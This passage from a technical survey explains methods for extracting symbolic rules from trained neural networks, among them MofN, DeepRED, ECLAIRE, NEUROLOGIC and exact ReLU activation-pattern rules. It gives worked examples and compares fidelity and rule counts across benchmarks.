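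Towell and Shavlik print the full set of nine MofN rules extracted from one promoter network with about 3,000 links. Under one rule, the minus35 region is present if at least 3 of 5 named letters are in place. Five of the nine rules could not be simplified, so they keep their weights and thresholds. These five are still oblique conditions, although each contains only two to four different weights. Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky" but far easier to understand than the network.

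The experts had included a set of rules about the twist of the DNA helix, but the network learned to ignore them, and the nine rules leave them out. SUBSET's rules for the same network also omit them, as do EITHER's, which do not come from a network. Towell and Shavlik take this as evidence that the parts of the sequence covered by the helix rules matter less than the biological theory suggested.

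### Agreement with the networks, and with their errors

To see how well the rules reproduced the networks, Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity on the training examples. They also worked it out separately for the examples that the network got right and those it got wrong:

| Problem and method | Overall fidelity | When the network is right | When the network is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promoters, MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |
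| Promoters, SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Splice junctions, MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Splice junctions, SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |

At least one of the figures for MofN on promoters must be slightly wrong, because the overall share cannot be higher than both of the shares it combines. Still, the figures clearly show that MofN's rules nearly always give the same answer as the network when the network is right, and usually give a different one when it is wrong.

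The promoter problem has only two answers, so when the rules disagree with a network that is wrong, the rules are right. MofN's rules therefore gave the right answer on about nine in ten of the training examples that the networks got wrong. An engineer who read the rules to find a network's faults would miss most of them.

Overall fidelity hardly reflects this, because the networks made few errors on their training examples. The splice-junction figures for MofN imply a network error rate of about 3%, or roughly 27 of the 900 sequences in a training set. Rules that disagreed with the network on all 27 and agreed with it on the rest would still have a fidelity of 97%.

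The fidelity comparison with SUBSET is also somewhat biased towards MofN, because MofN used the training examples to decide which clusters to drop and where to set the thresholds, and Towell and Shavlik then measured fidelity on the same examples. SUBSET used only the weights. The accuracy results avoid this problem because they come from test sequences, but they don't measure fidelity.

A further experiment used the MONKS problems, an artificial test with only 432 possible inputs, so one can try them all. In one of these problems, the answer is "yes" if exactly two of six conditions are true. Expressing this takes either 15 conjunctions with six conditions each or a single rule requiring at least 2 of the 6 and not at least 3 of the 6. Towell and Shavlik introduced errors into the correct rules and used KBANN to build networks from the damaged versions. They trained each network on more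 and more examples until the network and both sets of extracted rules were right for all 432 inputs.

In seven of the 15 damaged versions of the exactly-two problem, the network could not learn its training data, and Towell and Shavlik left these out of their charts. In all but one of the remaining cases, MofN's rules needed fewer examples than the network, so MofN could extract perfect rules from a network that still made errors. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the links with small weights had fitted coincidences in the training examples, and that MofN removed those links. This is plausible, and it would also explain why the rules sometimes did better than the networks on the DNA problems. When they changed the training to reduce overfitting, the promoter networks did as well as the rules.

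### Do the rules "exactly re-express the network"?

The fifth step forms rules from the network that the first four steps have produced, which has averaged weights, fewer links and new thresholds. Towell and Shavlik write that these rules "exactly re-express the network", but the match is not quite exact even for this altered network. With a sigmoid five times as steep as usual, a unit whose sum is 0.1 above its threshold has an activation of 0.62, while the rule treats it as fully on.

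Retraining the thresholds probably also explains some of the disagreement with wrong networks. This step is meant to bring the error rate back down after the earlier changes, so it moves the rules towards the right answers, and away from the network's answers where those are wrong. Someone who wanted fidelity could train the thresholds on the network's answers instead. SUBSET, which doesn't retrain anything, agreed with wrong networks somewhat more often than MofN did, although it agreed less overall. That fits this explanation, but there are too few errors to be sure.

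MofN is therefore only partly a weight-based method. It uses the weights to form clusters and run the arithmetic test, but it needs recorded activations for the other test and correct answers for retraining. The same network can yield different rules with different training examples. In the seven-input unit with a threshold of 10.0, for instance, a single training example with one heavy input and all four light inputs on is enough to keep the light cluster in the rule.

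### Encouraging clusters during training

Thrun objected in 1995 that methods that turn each unit into a rule often rely on special training, special starting weights or a special architecture, and so don't work for every network. This objection applied to MofN, which Towell and Shavlik said in 1991 was limited to KBANN networks because networks with random starting weights violate its assumptions. According to Craven, Towell also reported that MofN did not produce small, accurate rule sets from ordinary networks.

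Craven's MofN-SWS tries to create the clusters during training, so that no one has to supply rules beforehand. It uses soft weight-sharing, a technique that Nowlan and Hinton had developed to make networks more accurate. Training normally minimises the error E on the training examples. Soft weight-sharing adds a penalty for weights that don't belong to a cluster:

cost = λE − Σi log( Σj πj pj(wi) )

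Here wi is a weight, and each pj is a bell curve (a Gaussian) with its own centre μj and width σj. The number πj is that curve's share of the total, and λ controls how much the error counts compared with the penalty. The penalty is low when every weight lies close to the centre of some curve. Its effect on a single weight is a pull of

Σj rj(wi) × (μj − wi) / σj²

where rj(wi) is the probability that the weight belongs to curve j. Take a weight of 5.5 near a curve with centre 6 and width 0.5, and suppose that the other curves are too far away to matter. The pull is 0.5/0.25 = 2 towards 6. If the curve narrows to a width of 0.25, the pull rises to 8. The centres, widths and shares change during training along with the weights, so no one has to decide in advance where the clusters should be.

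The original technique clusters weights across the whole network, but MofN only needs clusters among the links into each unit, so Craven gave each hidden and output unit its own five curves. After training, he applied MofN as before.

He tested MofN-SWS on the promoter data and on a five-class version of NETtalk, a text-to-speech problem. Its rules classified 88.9% of the promoter test sequences correctly, compared with 92.1% for the networks. On NETtalk, the rules were 83.0% accurate and the networks 87.0%. Only the NETtalk difference was statistically significant. On both problems, the extracted rules were significantly more accurate than those C4.5 learned directly from the data. The extracted rules' fidelity, here measured on test examples, was 89.3% for promoters and 91.5% for NETtalk, slightly lower than that of TREPAN's trees for the same networks.

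Craven then left out soft weight-sharing and applied MofN to networks with ordinary training. To his surprise, it made little difference. The promoter results were essentially the same. On NETtalk the accuracy was 83.1% instead of 83.0%, with 16.0 rules on average instead of 17.5. The only clear benefit was shorter rules, with 616 conditions in total instead of 725. (Another of his tables gives 662 for the networks with soft weight-sharing.)

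This result seems to conflict with Towell's report that MofN failed on ordinary networks, and two problems are too few to show which is right. If Craven is right, MofN depends less on KBANN for its accuracy than Towell and Shavlik believed. But the extracted rules may still be hard to read, because without expert rules the hidden units have no names, and the NETtalk rules averaged about 35 conditions each even with soft weight-sharing. Craven adds that the rule set may grow with the size of the network, even if the network has learned a simple concept.

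Blasig (1994), whose work Craven also describes, pushed the weights towards −6, 0 or 6 and the thresholds towards odd multiples of 3. With weights of 6, one true condition contributes 6 and two contribute 12, so a threshold of 9 lies halfway between them and means "at least 2". A unit with such weights and threshold translates directly into a rule, without clustering or averaging afterwards.

### Matching weights to templates

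Another approach is to leave the weights unchanged and find the M-of-N rule they most resemble. Alexander and Mozer (1994), in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, do this with "weight templates". Each template is a region of possible weights that corresponds to one symbolic expression, with parameters that the algorithm adjusts to fit the unit. This extends earlier work by McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky, who assumed that every weight was either zero or a single large positive value.

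With seven inputs, each of which can be plain, negated or absent, there are 10,206 possible M-of-N rules. But Craven reports that Alexander and Mozer's method finds the best rule after considering a number of templates that grows only with the square of the number of inputs.

A template can give its N conditions weights of the same size and every other input a weight of zero. If its misfit is the sum of the squared differences from the real weights, the best template for a given N uses the N inputs with the largest weights, ignoring their signs, and takes the average size of those weights as the common size. Only one candidate is then needed for each pair of N and M, which makes 28 candidates for seven inputs and only 26,106 for a unit linked to all 228 inputs of the promoter network.

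For the seven-input unit with three heavy links, the misfit is 40.9 with two conditions, 4.9 with three and 21.2 with four, so N is 3. The threshold then determines M. With three weights of about 6.07, the natural thresholds for "1 of 3", "2 of 3" and "3 of 3" lie halfway between the possible sums, at about 3.0, 9.1 and 15.2. The unit's threshold of 10.9 is closest to 9.1, so the rule is "2 of 3", which MofN also finds.

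This calculation uses only the weights and needs no training examples, retraining or expert rules. But the closest template is not necessarily a correct rule. At this unit's threshold of 10.9, the rule is right for all 128 input patterns. If the threshold were 10.0, it would be closer to 9.1 and the match would look better, but the rule would be wrong for the three patterns with one heavy input and all four light ones on. The distance between weights and template is therefore a poor guide to how often the rule and the unit disagree, so one still has to check the rule against the unit's actual weights.

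## Chaining unit rules through hidden layers

The rules that MofN extracted from the promoter network refer to intermediate units such as "minus35", whose names came from the experts' rules. The hidden units of an ordinary network have no names, so a rule such as "if H1 and not H2, then yes" is of little use until someone replaces H1 and H2 with conditions on the inputs. If the units were step functions, this replacement would use only logic and add no errors, though it could produce an enormous number of rules. The units of most networks are not step functions, so the replacement can also introduce errors.

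### Replacing hidden conditions with inputs

Zilke, in *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, built a network by hand from small pieces that each compute the exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs, which is true when exactly one of them is true. Treated as step units, the three units of one piece are:

| Unit | Weights | Threshold | On when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H1 | 7 from x1, 7 from x2 | 10 | both inputs are true |
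| H2 | −7 from x1, −7 from x2 | −3 | neither input is true |
| O | −7 from H1, −7 from H2 | −3 | H1 and H2 are both off |

The rule for O is "if not H1 and not H2, then O". There are two ways for H1 to be off (x1 is false, or x2 is false) and two ways for H2 to be off (x1 is true, or x2 is true). Substitution pairs each way for H1 with each way for H2:

- if not x1 and x1, then O
- if not x1 and x2, then O
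- if not x2 and x1, then O
- if not x2 and x2, then O

The first and last rules can never apply, so deleting them leaves two rules that describe XOR. Simplification also removes any condition that a stricter one makes redundant, such as "x > 0.5" in a rule that also requires "x > 0.7", and any rule that a more general rule covers.

The number of combinations is the product of the rule counts for each hidden unit. Unit A, from the earlier examples, has four rules for being on and six for being off. If H1 and H2 were both like A, the single rule "if H1 and not H2, then yes" would expand into 4 × 6 = 24 candidate rules.

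The number of rules grows rapidly with depth. Suppose that every hidden condition has four rules with three conditions each. A condition on the first hidden layer then has 4 rules about inputs. A condition on the second has 4 × 4³ = 256, because each of the three conditions in each rule can be replaced in four ways. A condition on the third has 4 × 256³, or about 67 million.

Simplification usually removes many of these, but sometimes it can't remove any. Zilke's full network combines seven XOR pieces and outputs "yes" when an odd number of its eight inputs are true. Describing this function takes 2 rules for two inputs, 8 for four and 128 for eight. Each of the 128 rules needs all eight of its conditions, because changing any one input always changes the output. Describing this network, which has only 20 hidden units, therefore takes 1,024 conditions.

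### How rounding puts errors into the chain

Suppose that two sigmoid units feed an output unit with weights of 4 and 4, and that the output's threshold is 3. If both hidden units are read as on or off, either one contributes 4 when it is on, which is enough. The rule is therefore "if either hidden unit is on, then yes". But the network uses the actual activations:

| Activations | Weighted sum | Network's answer | Rule's answer |
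| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 and 0 | 2.4 | no | yes |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 3.2 | yes | no |

Even when the rules for the hidden units are correct about which units are above one half, the combined rule will still be wrong in both cases because it treats 0.6 as 1 and 0.4 as 0.

The network outputs "yes" when the two activations add up to more than 0.75. The on/off rule gives the same output whenever every activation is either at most 0.375 or above 0.75. If all pairs of activations between 0 and 1 were equally common, the rule's output would differ from the network's for 9.4% of them.

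Treating hidden units as binary is safe in Zilke's hand-built pieces, where H1 and H2 use logistic sigmoids and their activations are always below 0.05 or above 0.95. Ordinary training does not specifically push activations toward these extremes. *NN2Rules* (2022) points out that existing decompositional methods assume a single hidden layer of sigmoid units whose outputs are nearly binary. The assumption is even worse for ReLU units, because a unit that is "on" may have an activation of 0.1 or 10. In the example above, a ReLU activation of 0.1 would contribute only 0.4.

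Further layers pass these errors on and add their own, and Thrun warned of such cumulative errors as early as 1995. Suppose a rule has three conditions on hidden units, and the rules substituted for each condition are wrong on 5% of inputs. The combined rule can then be wrong on up to 15% of inputs, and it may supply a condition to the next layer.

One can correct the on/off error by using the weights to prove the range each activation must lie in. Most of the methods below instead simplify the network before extraction or allow more than one cutoff per unit.

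### Pruning the network and discretising its activations

Setiono and Liu's NeuroRule, from the 1990s, first removes as many links as possible and then replaces each hidden unit's continuous activation with a few discrete values. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017), in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, describe a pruning procedure of this kind for networks with one hidden layer:

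1. Train the network with a penalty on large weights, so that weights it does not need shrink towards zero.
2. Remove every link from a hidden unit to an output if the size of its weight is at most some small number η. Remove a link from an input to a hidden unit if its weight, multiplied by the hidden unit's weight to an output, has a size of at most η for every output.
3. If no link qualifies, remove the input link for which the largest of these products is smallest.
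4. Retrain. If the error is still acceptable, return to step 2. Otherwise restore the last acceptable weights and stop.

The product in step 2 measures how much of an input's influence can reach the output. An input link with a weight of 0.5 has little influence on the output if the hidden unit's strongest outgoing weight is 0.1, because the product is only 0.05.

Pruning reduces the number of conditions that can appear in a rule, and discretising deals with the rounding error. Suppose the activations of the two sigmoid units cluster around 0, 0.4 and 1. There are then nine combinations, and one can work out the output for each. The output is "yes" if either activation is 1 or both are 0.4. This rule is correct when both activations are 0.4, a case the on/off rule gets wrong.

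Some error remains because the cluster centre stands in for every value near it. Activations of 0.37 and 0.37 would fall into the 0.4 cluster, but they give a weighted sum of 2.96, so the network outputs "no". The table of combinations also grows quickly, reaching 1,024 entries for five hidden units with four values each.

A later variant deals with hidden units that still have many inputs after pruning. It treats each such unit as the output of its own small network, inserts a new hidden layer in front of it, then retrains and prunes again. González and colleagues explain that the method repeats these steps until every unit has only a few inputs.

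As with MofN, the rules describe a network that has been changed for extraction. That is acceptable if one wants a readable predictor and can deploy the pruned network. Someone who has to explain a network already in use must also check how often the pruned network agrees with it.

### CRED: a decision tree for each hidden condition

CRED, which Sato and Tsukimoto published in 2001, uses a decision tree to choose the cutoffs and leaves the network unchanged. It runs the training examples through a network with one hidden layer and records the hidden activations. It then uses the C4.5 algorithm to learn a decision tree that predicts the answer from those activations. For each cutoff in the resulting rules, it trains another tree to predict from the inputs whether the activation is above or below the cutoff.

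Zilke gives an example in which the first tree produces the rule "if h2 > 0.5 and h1 ≤ 0.6, then class 1". The trees for the two hidden conditions give four rules, one in each row:

| Hidden condition | Holds when |
| --- | --- |
| h2 > 0.5 | i0 > 0.5 |
| h2 > 0.5 | i1 = a and i0 ≤ 0.5 |
| h2 > 0.5 | i1 = b and i0 ≤ 0.5 |
| h1 ≤ 0.6 | i0 ≤ 0.4 |

Pairing each of the three rules for h2 with the one rule for h1 gives three combinations. One is impossible because it requires both "i0 > 0.5" and "i0 ≤ 0.4". In the other two, "i0 ≤ 0.4" makes "i0 ≤ 0.5" redundant. This leaves "if i0 ≤ 0.4 and i1 = a, then class 1" and "if i0 ≤ 0.4 and i1 = b, then class 1".

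A tree can distinguish 0.6 from 1 because it can use several cutoffs for the same unit. For the two sigmoid units, it might learn to output "yes" if either activation exceeds 0.75 or if both exceed 0.375. This corrects both of the on/off rule's errors but is still wrong for activations of 0.7 and 0.1, whose weighted sum is 3.2. The network's condition is oblique, meaning that its boundary slopes, because it depends on the sum of the two activations. Since the tree tests one activation at a time, it can only approximate this boundary in steps.

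Zilke notes that a single unit with weights of 1 and −1 can test whether one input is at least as large as another, but C4.5 may in the worst case need a separate cutoff for every training example. The weights would give the exact condition, but CRED does not read them.

### DeepRED: the same method for deep networks

DeepRED, which Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen published in 2016, extends CRED to any number of hidden layers:

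1. Run the training examples through the network and record every activation.
2. For one answer at a time, train a tree to predict it from the last hidden layer.
3. For each condition in that tree, train another tree that predicts it from the layer before. Continue until the conditions are about the inputs.
4. Substitute the rules into one another, starting at the output and moving back one layer at a time. After each substitution, delete impossible rules and redundant conditions.

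DeepRED trains only one tree for a condition that occurs several times, and it ignores hidden units that no tree uses. Before it starts, it can also remove the inputs whose absence least reduces the network's accuracy on the training examples, until the accuracy has fallen by a set amount.

Zilke tested DeepRED on five networks. He compared it with a simple query-based method, which gave C4.5 the same training examples labelled with the network's answers. Each run could use up to 10,000 MB of memory and 24 hours. Of 141 runs, 65 exceeded one of these limits. All the runs that ran out of memory did so during substitution, most often at the first merge.

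The results varied greatly between problems:

| Problem | Units in each layer | DeepRED | Query-based C4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XOR of eight inputs | 8-8-4-4-2-2-2 | 100% fidelity, 1,024 conditions | no better than chance |
| Artificial data, first set | 5-10-5-2 | about 93% fidelity, 12 conditions | about 92% fidelity, 265 conditions |
| Handwritten digits, zero or not | 784-10-5-2 | 94% fidelity, 120,426 conditions | about 94% fidelity, 8 conditions |

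The query-based method did much better than DeepRED on a second artificial dataset, which a decision tree could describe easily. Zilke concludes that DeepRED clearly won on two of the five problems.

In the first artificial problem, three rules had generated one of the two classes in the data. DeepRED's four rules captured two of them, with a cutoff of 0.38 where the original rule had 0.4. They missed the third, which compares x3 with x4 and x4 with x5, because an earlier step had removed x4 and x5 from the inputs.

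Substitution required so much computation on the digit network that DeepRED could not process it without first removing inputs. One run extracted 275,104 rules but ran out of time while calculating their fidelity. DeepRED also found a rule set with a single condition and 87% fidelity, but none of its successful runs produced a rule set as good as the query-based method's, which had eight conditions.

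### The XOR result and its limits

The best evidence that looking inside a network can help comes from XOR. C4.5 learned nothing that carried over to new cases, because it chooses one input at a time and no single input of an XOR function is informative. DeepRED found perfect rules from 150 of the 256 possible input combinations.

It could do this because the network solves the problem in pieces. For XOR of four inputs, the examples 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 are enough, because they contain all four combinations of the first two inputs, of the last two inputs, and of the two intermediate results. A method that uses only the answers would have to guess the output for the other 12 inputs.

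But Zilke had set the weights of this network by hand. González and colleagues trained fully connected networks with the same layers and could not repeat the result, even when the training data included every possible input. When DeepRED used only some of the inputs to extract rules from these networks, the accuracy on the rest never exceeded 50%, and it fell as the number of examples increased. Most of the logic was between the inputs and the first hidden layer, where each rule depended on most of the inputs, so DeepRED's trees could not learn it in small pieces.

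González and colleagues therefore retrained such networks to give them fewer links and more extreme activations. They tried removing links one at a time, starting with those between units that had lost few others. After each removal they retrained the network, and they restored the link if accuracy fell too far. They found that having fewer links made rule extraction considerably easier, and that a single cutoff per hidden unit was enough once the activations were close to their minimum or maximum. So the advantage of DeepRED over a query-based method depends heavily on how what the network learned is organised, and one cannot assume that this organisation is favourable in a network that someone else has trained.

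### ECLAIRE: replacing whole rules instead of single conditions

REM-D, a successor of DeepRED, uses C5.0 instead of C4.5 and, as El Mekkaoui and colleagues explain, merges rules as soon as it generates them. This saves memory, but REM-D still substitutes one condition at a time, so the number of rules can grow exponentially.

ECLAIRE avoids this by translating the whole "if" part of a hidden rule together, using a single tree over the inputs. Suppose one hidden rule has two conditions, another has three, and each condition translates into five input rules. Substituting for each condition separately gives 5² + 5³ = 150 combinations. If each whole "if" part translates into five input rules, the total is 10.

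Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prove that ECLAIRE runs in polynomial time. With C5.0, its running time grows in proportion to dN³m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of samples and m the number of units in the widest layer. ECLAIRE treats each hidden layer separately, so errors do not pass from one layer to the next. It pools the rules from all the layers and chooses the answer by a vote among them, so a single rule can be outvoted.

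They tested it on six tasks. XOR here means 1,000 random points with ten features, of which only two matter. The two METABRIC tasks concern breast cancer, MAGIC and MiniBooNE are particle physics data, and the last task is to recognise 26 letters. The query-based method, PedC5.0, trains C5.0 on the same samples labelled with the network's answers. Each entry gives the fidelity and the average number of rules:

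| Task | Hidden layers | DeepRED with C5.0 | REM-D | ECLAIRE | PedC5.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XOR | 64, 32, 16 | 88.1%, 9,150 | 88.2%, 3,337 | 91.4%, 87 | 53.0%, 1 |
| METABRIC, subtype | 128, 16 | 92.3%, 4,141 | 92.3%, 1,573 | 94.7%, 48 | 93.0%, 22 |
| METABRIC, tissue type | 128, 16 | 89.3%, 599 | 89.4%, 71 | 89.4%, 30 | 89.3%, 13 |
| MAGIC | 64, 32, 16 | 81.0%, 5,143 | 81.1%, 3,617 | 87.4%, 396 | 85.4%, 58 |
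| MiniBooNE | 128, 64, 32, 16, 8 | 86.4%, 263 | 87.3%, 1,183 | 94.6%, 1,485 | 94.1%, 151 |
| Letters | 128, 64 | 4.1%, 16,203 | 4.0%, 13,144 | 55.7%, 1,219 | 60.3%, 468 |

ECLAIRE is better than the two earlier methods, and its rule counts are more stable. On XOR, the standard deviation was 16 rules for ECLAIRE and about 16,000 for DeepRED. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the difference to the substitution step, where combining rules from different trees multiplies small differences between the trees.

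The comparison with PedC5.0 is much less favourable to ECLAIRE. Apart from XOR, ECLAIRE's fidelity was 0.1 to 2 points higher on four tasks and 4.6 points lower on letters. It also used two to ten times as many rules. On MiniBooNE, it took 49 minutes, while PedC5.0 took a minute and a half. On the METABRIC tissue task, 91.3% of the samples belong to one class, so a fidelity of 89% is not very informative about any of the methods.

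Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that letters are difficult because, with 26 classes, few samples satisfy any one hidden rule, so the next tree has very unbalanced data. When they let ECLAIRE use the input features as an additional layer, its fidelity rose to 64.7% and it produced 1,842 rules.

PedC5.0 is also a weak representative of query-based extraction. It asks for the network's answers only on existing samples, although a query-based method can create as many new inputs as it likes. Its failure on XOR therefore does not show that queries are insufficient for the problem. (More queries do not always help, however. González and colleagues cite a comparison of TREPAN variants in which the one that created no new examples did best.)

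### What recorded activations cannot guarantee

CRED, DeepRED and ECLAIRE use the weights only to run examples through the network, and learn their rules from the recorded activations. Suppose a ReLU unit is off for every recorded example. Changing its outgoing weights to any values would leave the records the same, so all three methods would return the same rules, even if the network now answered differently whenever that unit was on.

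None of the three can therefore prove that a rule is sound, because substitution is exact but the rules being substituted are generalised from a sample. A fidelity of 94.6% on test examples is an estimate for inputs of the same kind, as it is for rules learned from the network's outputs. The activations may help a tree find a pattern that it would otherwise miss, as in XOR, but they do not prove that the pattern always holds. Exact methods for ReLU networks instead use the weights to derive a rule for each region of inputs.

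### Stopping at a hidden layer

*NEUROLOGIC* avoids chaining altogether by choosing one hidden layer and writing rules about its units. It sets a cutoff t for each unit and measures how well the cutoff separates a class from the others:

purity = (share of the class with activation at least t) + (share of the other inputs with activation below t)

A purity of 2 means perfect separation. If 90% of the inputs in a class are above the cutoff and 80% of the others are below it, the purity is 1.7. The method keeps the units with the highest purity for each class and records which combinations of them are on for inputs in that class. A decision tree then reduces these combinations to a shorter list of rules. Finally, other methods translate each hidden condition into conditions on the inputs.

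On four of the tasks that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used, NEUROLOGIC produced 4 to 11 rules on average, compared with 30 to 392 for ECLAIRE. Its fidelity was higher than ECLAIRE's on MAGIC (90.8%) and METABRIC tissue type (92.0%), but lower on XOR (90.3%) and METABRIC subtype (92.7%). CGXPLAIN, a 2023 method based on linear programming, had higher fidelity than NEUROLOGIC on three of the four tasks and similarly short rule lists. NEUROLOGIC was faster than both, taking at most 17 seconds.

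A larger test used DistilBERT, a language model with six layers and about 66 million parameters, trained to classify the emotion of a tweet as anger, joy, optimism or sadness. Rules about the first layer classified 38.9% of the test tweets correctly, and rules about the sixth classified 80.58% correctly, compared with 80.59% for the model itself.

These two figures are almost identical, but they measure accuracy. If the rules and the model made their errors on different tweets, they would disagree on nearly 39% of all tweets, so fidelity could be as low as 61%. The rules also have conditions on units in the last of the six layers, so anyone who applies them must still run almost the whole model to find out which conditions hold.

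Translating the conditions into words was harder. NEUROLOGIC hides a keyword from the model and checks whether a hidden condition changes from true to false. For sadness, the sixth-layer condition depended on words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression". The translated rules for sadness had an F1 score of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for a standard emotion dictionary. (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.) A score of about one half suggests that the words capture only part of what the hidden units respond to.

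NeSyFOLD, by Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, does something similar for image classifiers. These networks contain filters, groups of units that respond to the same visual pattern at different places in an image. NeSyFOLD records how strongly each filter in the last filter layer responds to each training image, then applies a cutoff to mark the filter as on or off. It learns rules from the resulting table and uses them in place of the layers that follow. It then labels filters with the objects found in the image regions that activate them, which gives rules such as "if bed, then bedroom". Because NeSyFOLD learns the rules only from the table, they have the same limits as other rules learned from recorded activations. The labels add another source of error, because a filter may respond to more than one kind of object.

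### Keeping the layers in the rules

Another option is to keep each layer's rules separate and have a computer chain them when an answer is needed. Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, extract trees layer by layer, much as DeepRED does, but store the result as a logic program. They report that the program's size grows in proportion to the network's, because one layer's rules are not substituted into the next layer's.

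Their example is a network trained on XOR of two inputs, with hidden layers of four and two units. The program has six rules, two of which give the final answer. The answer is 0 if one unit in the second hidden layer has an activation of at most −0.372, and 1 if the program cannot derive this. The other four rules trace this condition back to the inputs. It holds if a unit in the first hidden layer has an activation either at most 0.223 or above 0.746. The first happens when both inputs are 0, and the second when both are 1.

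The cutoff of −0.372 comes from the data. The unit takes only four values in the records, and any cutoff between the neighboring values −0.372 and −0.231 would separate the two answers equally well. The choice of cutoff does not matter with four possible inputs, since the records cover them all. With continuous inputs, an activation of −0.3 could occur, and the records would not show which answer the network gives.

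Using "cannot show" brings back a problem from single units. If the rules for the hidden condition miss a case where it holds, the program answers 1 for that case instead of leaving it undecided.

Trieu and Son tested the method on two artificial problems. On the ten-feature XOR data, they used networks with one hidden layer of 32 to 128 units. The networks classified 95.1% to 96.3% of the test examples correctly, and the programs classified 92.6% to 94% correctly. When three features mattered instead of two, the networks' accuracy was 90.3% to 92.3% and the programs' was 80.7% to 83.4%.

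They also found ECLAIRE less stable than their own method. For one network design, ECLAIRE's accuracy was 99.5% on one part of the data and about 65% on another. But it is meant to combine evidence from several hidden layers, and these networks had only one.

The programs were useful for redesigning a network. Trieu and Son scored each hidden unit by multiplying how many times it appears in the "then" parts of rules by how many times it appears in the "if" parts. Only a few of the 128 units had high scores. A new network with 10 hidden units was as accurate as the original, at 92.1% compared with 91.9%.

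Trieu and Son define fidelity as the program's accuracy as a percentage of the network's, which differs from the share of inputs on which the two agree. For the 128-unit network on the three-feature problem, the program's accuracy was 83.4% and the network's was 91.9%, so fidelity by this definition is 90.8%. With those accuracies, the two could agree on anywhere from 75.3% to 91.5% of inputs.

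## Converting a whole network into rules without approximation

One can convert a ReLU network into rules without rounding its activations. As long as the same units are on, the network's output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, because each unit outputs either zero or a linear function of what it receives.

### One rule for each activation pattern

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

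h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

The answer is "yes" if h1 − h2 > 0.5. There are four activation patterns, and each fixes a region of inputs on which the network is linear:

| h1 | h2 | Region | h1 − h2 | "Yes" when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| off | off | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | 0 | never |
| on | off | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | x1 + x2 − 1 | x1 + x2 > 1.5 |
| off | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 > x2 | x2 − x1 | never |
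| on | on | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2 | 2x2 − 1 | x2 > 0.75 |

In the third row x2 − x1 is negative, so the answer is always "no". This leaves two rules:

- if x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 > 1.5, then yes
- if x1 > x2 and x2 > 0.75, then yes

Neither rule needs the condition "x1 + x2 > 1" because its other conditions imply it. With "otherwise no" added, the rules are sound and complete for all real-valued inputs. They also distinguish inputs that would look the same if each hidden unit were read only as on or off. For example, both hidden units are on at (0.9, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.7), but the answer is "yes" at the first point and "no" at the second.

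These two rules are equivalent to the single rule "if x2 > 0.75 and x1 + x2 > 1.5, then yes". The line x1 = x2 separates them only because h2 switches on there. Rules derived from activation patterns follow the network's internal divisions, so there can be more rules than are needed to describe its output.

### How many regions there can be

With n hidden units there are 2^n patterns, but some may be impossible. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on at a flat boundary, which is a line if there are two inputs. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so at least one of the eight patterns for three units never occurs. For one hidden layer with n units and d inputs, the number of regions is at most

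C(n,0) + C(n,1) + ... + C(n,d)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k units from n. For 50 units and 10 inputs this comes to about 13.4 billion. That is far fewer than the 1.1 quadrillion patterns, but still far too many to read. If there are at least as many inputs as units, the bound is 2^n and rules nothing out.

Further layers can divide each region again. A trained network may have far fewer regions than the bound allows, and some of them, like two of the four above, contain no "yes" answers.

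### Trees that test every hidden unit

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, arranges the patterns as a tree in which each node tests whether one hidden unit is on. After the first layer's tests, each branch has its own "effective weights" for the second layer, found by removing the units that are off and multiplying the remaining weights together. The second layer's tests are therefore also oblique conditions on the inputs, and the same step works for every later layer.

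The tree has one level for each hidden unit, so a first layer of 64 units already gives 2^64 branches, about 18 quintillion. Aytekin calls this intractable but notes that deleting contradictory branches does not change any answer.

His example is a network trained to compute y = x² from 5,000 points between −2.5 and 2.5. It has two hidden layers of two units each. The units are leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative sums by 0.3 instead of setting them to 0, but this still gives two linear pieces for each unit. The full tree has 16 leaves, and only five remain after cleaning:

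| Input | Output |
| --- | --- |
| x below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| x above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

This is short enough for a reader to spot faults. The output is negative when x is between about −0.12 and 0.21, although no square is negative. At x = 5, far outside the training data, the output is about 14.5 instead of 25.

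Aytekin also suggests deleting leaves that no training example reaches, if the application can treat inputs that reach them as invalid. The pruned tree is no longer equivalent to the network on all inputs. His claim that the equivalence holds for "any activation function" requires allowing infinite trees, because a smooth function such as the sigmoid has infinitely many linear pieces, so even one unit needs infinitely many branches. Aytekin concedes that this might not be useful.

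An earlier algorithm, EC-DT, builds the same kind of tree and writes out the rules. Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, tested it on networks with two hidden layers of five units each. Its fidelity was 100% on all 20 tasks, as the construction guarantees. They compared it with C5.0 trained on the network's answers. The rule counts are averages:

| Task | C5.0 fidelity | C5.0 rules | EC-DT rules |
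| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room occupancy | 99.95% | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Skin colour | 91.9% | 48.3 | 28.9 |
| Balance scale | 84.6% | 19.0 | 20.4 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 84.9% | 86.4 | 109.9 |
| Collecting sheep | 94.2% | 791.3 | 232.0 |

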